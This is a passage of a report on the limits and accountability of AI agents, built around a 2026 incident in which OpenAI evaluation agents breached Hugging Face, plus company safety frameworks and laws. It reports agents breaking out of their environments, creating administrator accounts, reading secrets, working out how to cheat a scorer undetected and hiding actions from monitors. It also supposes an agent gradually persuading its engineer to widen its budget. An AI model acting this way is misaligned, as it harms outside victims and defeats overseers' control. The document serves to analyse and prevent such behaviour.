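The biggest change may be where OpenAI runs its monitors. In July, it already had systems that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitors now cover most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

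### Tracing an agent to its operator

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then used other language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

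The analysis showed what the attacker had done but not who it was. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent system but could not tell which model powered it, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. It learned the source from OpenAI four days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used, which helped to confirm the link. If OpenAI had missed its third alert as well, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the source.

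*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for outsiders to identify an agent without this kind of luck. Each running instance of an AI system would have an identifier, with information that the parties dealing with it can look up. After an incident, an investigator could find out whom to question, and anyone affected would know whom to ask to shut a malfunctioning system down. The lookup could also show whether the system has a safety certificate.

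If the website agent's requests carried an identifier, the supplier could find it in its log at 02:10, look up the contact and reach the company's engineer while the session was still running. The delegation tokens proposed by South and colleagues would not help here, because they prove that someone authorised an agent, and nobody authorised this one to use the supplier's key. In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues treat linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company as a separate task from identifying the agent, since knowing which agent acted doesn't by itself show who is responsible.

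Privacy is an obvious objection. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the websites it visits can combine their records and learn a great deal about the person it works for. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, discuss this risk and the danger that whoever collects such information gains too much power. One technical remedy is to use a different identifier for each site. An issuer with a secret key *K* could compute

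*p* = HMAC(*K*, *agent*, *site*),

with the same function that protects macaroons. Two sites can't tell that their identifiers belong to one agent, but the issuer can recompute them and find the operator after an incident. The issuer then becomes a target, because a thief who obtains *K* and the list of agents can undo the protection. Someone also has to decide when the issuer must reveal a name. If it answers every complaint, the identifiers hide little, and if it demands a court order, the supplier won't reach anyone on the same night.

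Identifiers also don't help with agents that carry none, and a criminal has no reason to attach one to an attacking agent. An agent that has left its intended environment may also have bypassed the software that adds the identifier, so the agents that entered Hugging Face might well have arrived without one. Requiring identifiers for particular services is more practical than refusing all traffic without one, which would also shut out people and ordinary programs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

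A company can make its agent easier to trace without a new system by registering a security contact for the fixed address of the agent's proxy. Anyone who finds that address in a log then knows whom to call. This fails if the agent finds a route around the proxy, but it covers ordinary mistakes.

### Containment and clean-up

OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and one created an administrator account at 16:48, almost five hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut off outgoing network access for this type of workload.

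OpenAI began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch because deleting accounts was not enough to restore them. On 19 July, agents in a separate run had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. As long as such material exists, someone may be able to replace each deleted account with a new one.

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using this family of research models by 23 July, but found another version still in use on 29 July. A complete inventory of running models, made before the incident, would have shortened the search. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and stop evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of workload.

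On day 21 the engineer should first cut the agent's network connection, which stops further access to the supplier whatever the session is doing. She should not give the agent an hour to finish its work, as the company does in the planned shutdown on day 30. Before deleting anything, she should copy the disk, the notes and the logs. On 5 July, OpenAI similarly preserved the storage of the compromised service before rebuilding it. She should also check whether the agent saved the supplier's key in its notes or passed it to a helper, since either could allow access to continue after the session ends.

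### What OpenAI found about the causes

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Per task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board. This effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, because an agent naturally works longest on a task it can't solve. OpenAI concludes that impossible tasks and persistence both contributed, and it is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

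OpenAI also found that in one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, especially when their assigned tools did not work. Some then received a reward for the result, which reinforced the probing.

METR and Redwood told Forlini that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could cheat without being detected, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI adds that its scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

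OpenAI says customers' agents would behave very differently. In a test it built after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt of its production models. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and its technical report calls the experiments preliminary. The report also attributes the figure to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another. "Can drop" suggests the best result rather than an average. Even if the figure is right, a company that runs many agents may still see breaches at a hundredth of the original rate.

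### Telling those affected

On day 21 the supplier doesn't know that anyone has read its customer list. It can't replace the key or warn its own customers until the company tells it. The delay depends on how soon the company discovers the breach and how quickly it then tells the supplier, and it varies widely across the 2026 cases.

| Case | Access | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI told the company on 20 July | 9 days |
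| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the first |

Nearly all of the delay in the Hugging Face case was in detection, because OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. The 84 days for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, cover both discovery and notice. Without the date on which the developer found out, it is unclear whether its monitoring was slow or it waited to tell the government. Anthropic's breaches also happened during evaluations. The date given for Anthropic is that of a public statement, and an affected organisation may have heard earlier. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported breaches in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

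The public still doesn't know how many incidents have occurred. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint mentions non-public data OpenAI's models accessed on Australian government websites in June. It also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the complaint says the company had made only 27 of these public.

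The 80 cases come from OpenAI's own reporting and may not all involve outsiders, so the gap doesn't prove that 50 victims are still uninformed. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about them (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

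The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A common log would let outsiders compare how long each company takes to detect a breach and give notice, but it would still depend on companies recording incidents that make them look bad.

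The website company can contact the supplier before finishing its investigation. A first message on the morning of day 22 can give the time of access, the address it came from, the last few characters of the key and the name of someone to call. With these details, the supplier can replace the key and search its log, which may show other uses of the key that the company could not see.

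## Company policies, laws and legal capacity

The shop's engineer controls her agent's keys, servers and budget, but she didn't make the model it runs on. The model's developer decides whether the model is fit to train further or to sell. The law determines who must report a breach like the one on day 21 and who must compensate the supplier for it.

### What triggers a duty at the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that describes dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

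The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability levels for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. OpenAI undertakes not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI put autonomous replication and long-range autonomy in a separate group of research topics, for which it was still working out how harm might arise and how to test for it. Under this version, a finding that a model can copy itself to new machines does not by itself trigger the safeguard requirements for High or Critical models.

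Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the skills it had first described justified the stricter standard. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no replication threshold.

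Anthropic's most relevant threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Because the definition includes access, a company can cross the threshold by giving an existing model wider permissions. Anthropic promises to report on such systems' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in a Risk Report every three to six months. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

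Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. The September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* described an exploratory level at which a model's reasoning could let it undermine human control, but set no explicit criteria for how much of this risk to accept. The latest version found (Google DeepMind, 2026) is dated 17 April. It merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which calls the new governance section thin.

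| Company | Trigger closest to an agent's limits | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical level in cybersecurity or self-improvement | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Management, with a Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic | Autonomous systems with access to sensitive assets | A published risk analysis | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
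| Google DeepMind | Critical level for automated AI research | A review of the safety argument before release, and before large-scale internal use | Google's own governance bodies |

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. No outsider can veto a decision at any of the three companies.

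A threshold that a company sets for itself can also be too high or too vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that one route to OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the normal speed for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years of ordinary progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal speed. The paper proposes that OpenAI stop when its models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR's method and judged by an independent body. This trigger would be clearer, but METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so someone would first have to build a test with longer tasks.

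### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this pause followed the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model.

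The second pause followed the September training run in which a model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents reached the live internet through unknown software flaws and wrong settings. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a harder route may exist.

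Outside evidence on the repairs is incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

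The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most directly relevant to limits on agents. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. AISI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measured hacking skill, so they don't show whether the newer model stays within its scope more reliably.

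The levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measure a model's capability, not its propensity to stay within scope. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. As of 28 September, OpenAI was still writing the rules for this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains.

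### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the release of a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards. Anthropic replaced this approach on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

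Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses influence and the chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

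The second commitment has a weakness that becomes clear if every company adopts it. Write *c*ᵢ = 1 if company *i* takes the costly precautions and 0 if it doesn't. If each does only what the rule demands, then

*c*ᵢ = 1 exactly when *c*ⱼ = 1 for every other company *j*.

Two or more companies can satisfy this rule by all being careful or all being careless, so it can keep a careful industry careful but can't make a careless one improve. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

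Companies' written policies have been a poor guide to what they do. OpenAI paused twice, and Anthropic, after withdrawing its pledge, delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. These pauses were voluntary, so the same managers could decide differently next time.

On 1 December, OpenAI proposed shared limits instead. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability level. OpenAI suggests basing these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not measure which tools or credentials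 an agent holds. The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced.

### Public rules as of December 2026

The main AI laws address the five properties mostly by requiring developers to study severe risks. None of them caps an agent's budget or forbids the agent to keep an access key after a task.

| Rule and status | Properties it reaches | Whom it addresses | What they must show | Penalty |
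|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk: binding | Persistence and permitted actions, through risk assessment | Developers that put the most powerful models on the EU market | Tests, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice: voluntary | The same, in more detail | Developers that sign it | A safety framework and a report on each model | None of its own |
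| California's SB 53: binding since January 2026 | Permitted actions, and loss of control | Developers of very large models | A published framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: applies from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Large developers | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
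| Singapore's framework for agentic AI: guidance | Credentials and permitted actions | Organisations that deploy agents | Nothing to a regulator | None |
| White House accord: voluntary | None by name | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls and outside assessment | None |

These laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Neither threshold limits how much compute an agent may rent. The US proposal for cloud providers to check their customers would come closer to doing so, but it is not in force. Payment law deals with an agent's money mostly by holding the account owner responsible.

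The EU's code of practice is the most explicit about autonomous systems. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must consider whether a model can replicate itself, evade oversight or use tools, and whether it tends to seek power. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and justify that choice to the EU's AI Office. They must also file a first report on any serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and such breaches include a model copying out its own weights. Developers that don't sign must comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

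The EU AI Act has a gap for models that never reach the market. Its recitals exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might fall into that gap, although the attack itself complicates the argument.

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The state attorney general enforces the law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful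 human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would probably not qualify under that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

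SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and they can be penalized if they don't. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but the companies still choose what to promise. The penalties are also modest. The largest is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million. The EU's maximum for a developer with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million, or 3%.

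California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older law. CBS News reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general wants the court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up profits from the practices he challenges, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, gives the civil penalty as $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, though it could count them differently. A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter much more than the money.

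These rules leave most of the checking to the developers. Illinois' SB 315 concerns outside audits, in which someone else compares a company's promises with its practice. OpenAI has begun something similar under the White House accord of 29 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors may get source code, training data and unreleased models, far more than most outsiders see. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so the government can't fine a company that ends the access.

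For the company with the website agent, Singapore's framework is the most practical of these texts, although it is not binding. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, give agents traceable identities, name the people responsible, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action. NIST's concept paper on agent identity is not binding either. The company has no frontier model, so it has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its duties to other people come from ordinary law.

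### Who has to keep an agent's promises

The law gives rights and duties to human beings and to organisations it recognises as persons, such as companies. An AI system is neither, so it generally can't own property, sign a contract in its own name or be sued. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court decided that a machine can't be an author under the Copyright Act, partly because the Act assumes that an author can own property.

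Suppose on day 14 the website agent accepts a 12-month server contract at $30 a month, or $360, although its envelope allows only $200. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract for the parties that use them, even if no person knew about or reviewed the deal. The company would therefore probably owe the $360, because the envelope is an internal document that the provider never saw. A restricted card token or a signed mandate puts the company in a better position, because the provider receives the limit along with the order.

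Courts have mostly treated software as a tool through which its user acts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

Contracts that software makes by mistake are harder to resolve. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. Singapore's Court of Appeal held the platform to the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of an error, it looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test suits an AI agent less well than software with a fixed pricing rule, because there may be no person who considered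 the transaction before the agent proposed it.

Similar rules apply to harm outside a contract. If the supplier from day 21 sues, the website company can't avoid liability by blaming the agent. In California, a statute in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The supplier must still prove the rest of its case, such as carelessness and a resulting loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured individuals claim compensation, so it would not help a supplier that is a company.

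### A company that software controls

Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an AI system might control assets without being a legal person. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form that can own property, make contracts and sue.

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member, or owner.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which it does whatever a particular software system decides.
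3. She transfers money or other assets to the LLC.
4. She leaves the company and doesn't replace herself.

The LLC still owns the assets, but the software now makes every decision about them and no human member can overrule it. Many state laws dissolve an LLC after it has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that under some statutes the operating agreement can override this rule. Another version uses two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so neither ever lacks a member.

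Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), rejects this reading. He argues that legislatures wrote these statutes for businesses with human owners, and that courts would not interpret a gap in the wording as permission for a company with no human owners. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks the structure could work and is dangerous for that reason, since it would appeal most to criminals and terrorists. He also doubts that states would close the gap on their own, because they compete for company registration fees.

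Scherer's objection is strong in court, but the matter may never get there. A bank or cloud provider usually sees a registered company with valid papers and doesn't ask how it makes its decisions. An ordinary LLC whose inattentive owner approves whatever the software proposes would work almost as well, and it is plainly legal. Ownership checks would not detect this, because the owner is a real person.

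Some US states have legislated against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute also denies personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Neither law clearly blocks Bayern's structure, in which the LLC is the legal person and the AI only directs it.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems the capacity to own or control property, including financial accounts, and bar them from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. It would leave responsibility for harm with the people and companies behind the system. A human manager could still follow the software's advice every time, but a court would have a person to hold responsible. The bill lapses at the end of the legislature's 2026 session unless it becomes law first.

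### Can anyone check the Beijing red lines?

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a statement of red lines for AI. Two of the red lines are that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and that none should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". The statement doesn't bind any government or company, and it lacks the definitions needed to apply it.

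A program can check approval if somebody defines a copy. Let *C* be the set of all running copies of an agent, and let *ok(c)* be true if a person signed an approval before copy *c* started, the approval names the model and the machine, and nobody has withdrawn it. The rule is then

*ok(c)* is true for every *c* in *C*.

For the website agent, the harness could refuse to start a second instance without such a record. An automatic message telling the agent to use its best judgement would fail the check because no person signed it. But the red line also covers new systems of similar ability, so a helper running on the same model may count as a copy. If it does, the engineer would have to approve every helper, and she would soon stop reading the requests. The word "improve" is even vaguer, since an agent that adds a useful note to its memory has slightly improved itself.

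The words "be able to" make the rule stricter, because an agent that has never copied itself could still break it by having the ability to. To enforce the rule, the company needs to test for that ability as well as keep a list of copies. Nobody can compile a list of copies for a model with public weights.

"Unduly" has no obvious measure, but three substitutes are possible.

| "Undue" means more than | How to check it | What it misses |
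|---|---|---|
| The principal allowed | Evaluate the envelope, *E(G)* | A principal who allows far too much |
| The task needs | Compare the holdings with the smallest set that would do the job | Nothing in principle, but the smallest set depends on the agent's plan |
| A fixed public ceiling | Providers count money or processors | Holdings split between providers or accounts |

The first option is the easiest to use, and a company can adopt it today. An international rule would also need the third, because a government or company that wants a powerful agent can set very high limits for it. A ceiling of, say, 1,000 processors would be arbitrary, but an inspector could check compliance by counting the processors.

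All three leave an agent's influence over people unmeasured. Suppose the website agent persuades the engineer, through a series of reasonable requests, to raise its budget from $200 to $2,000 and to let it open accounts. She signs each change, and *E(G)* stays true throughout because she has changed *E*. Noticing the increase requires comparing today's envelope with the one from day 1, and someone other than the engineer should do this.
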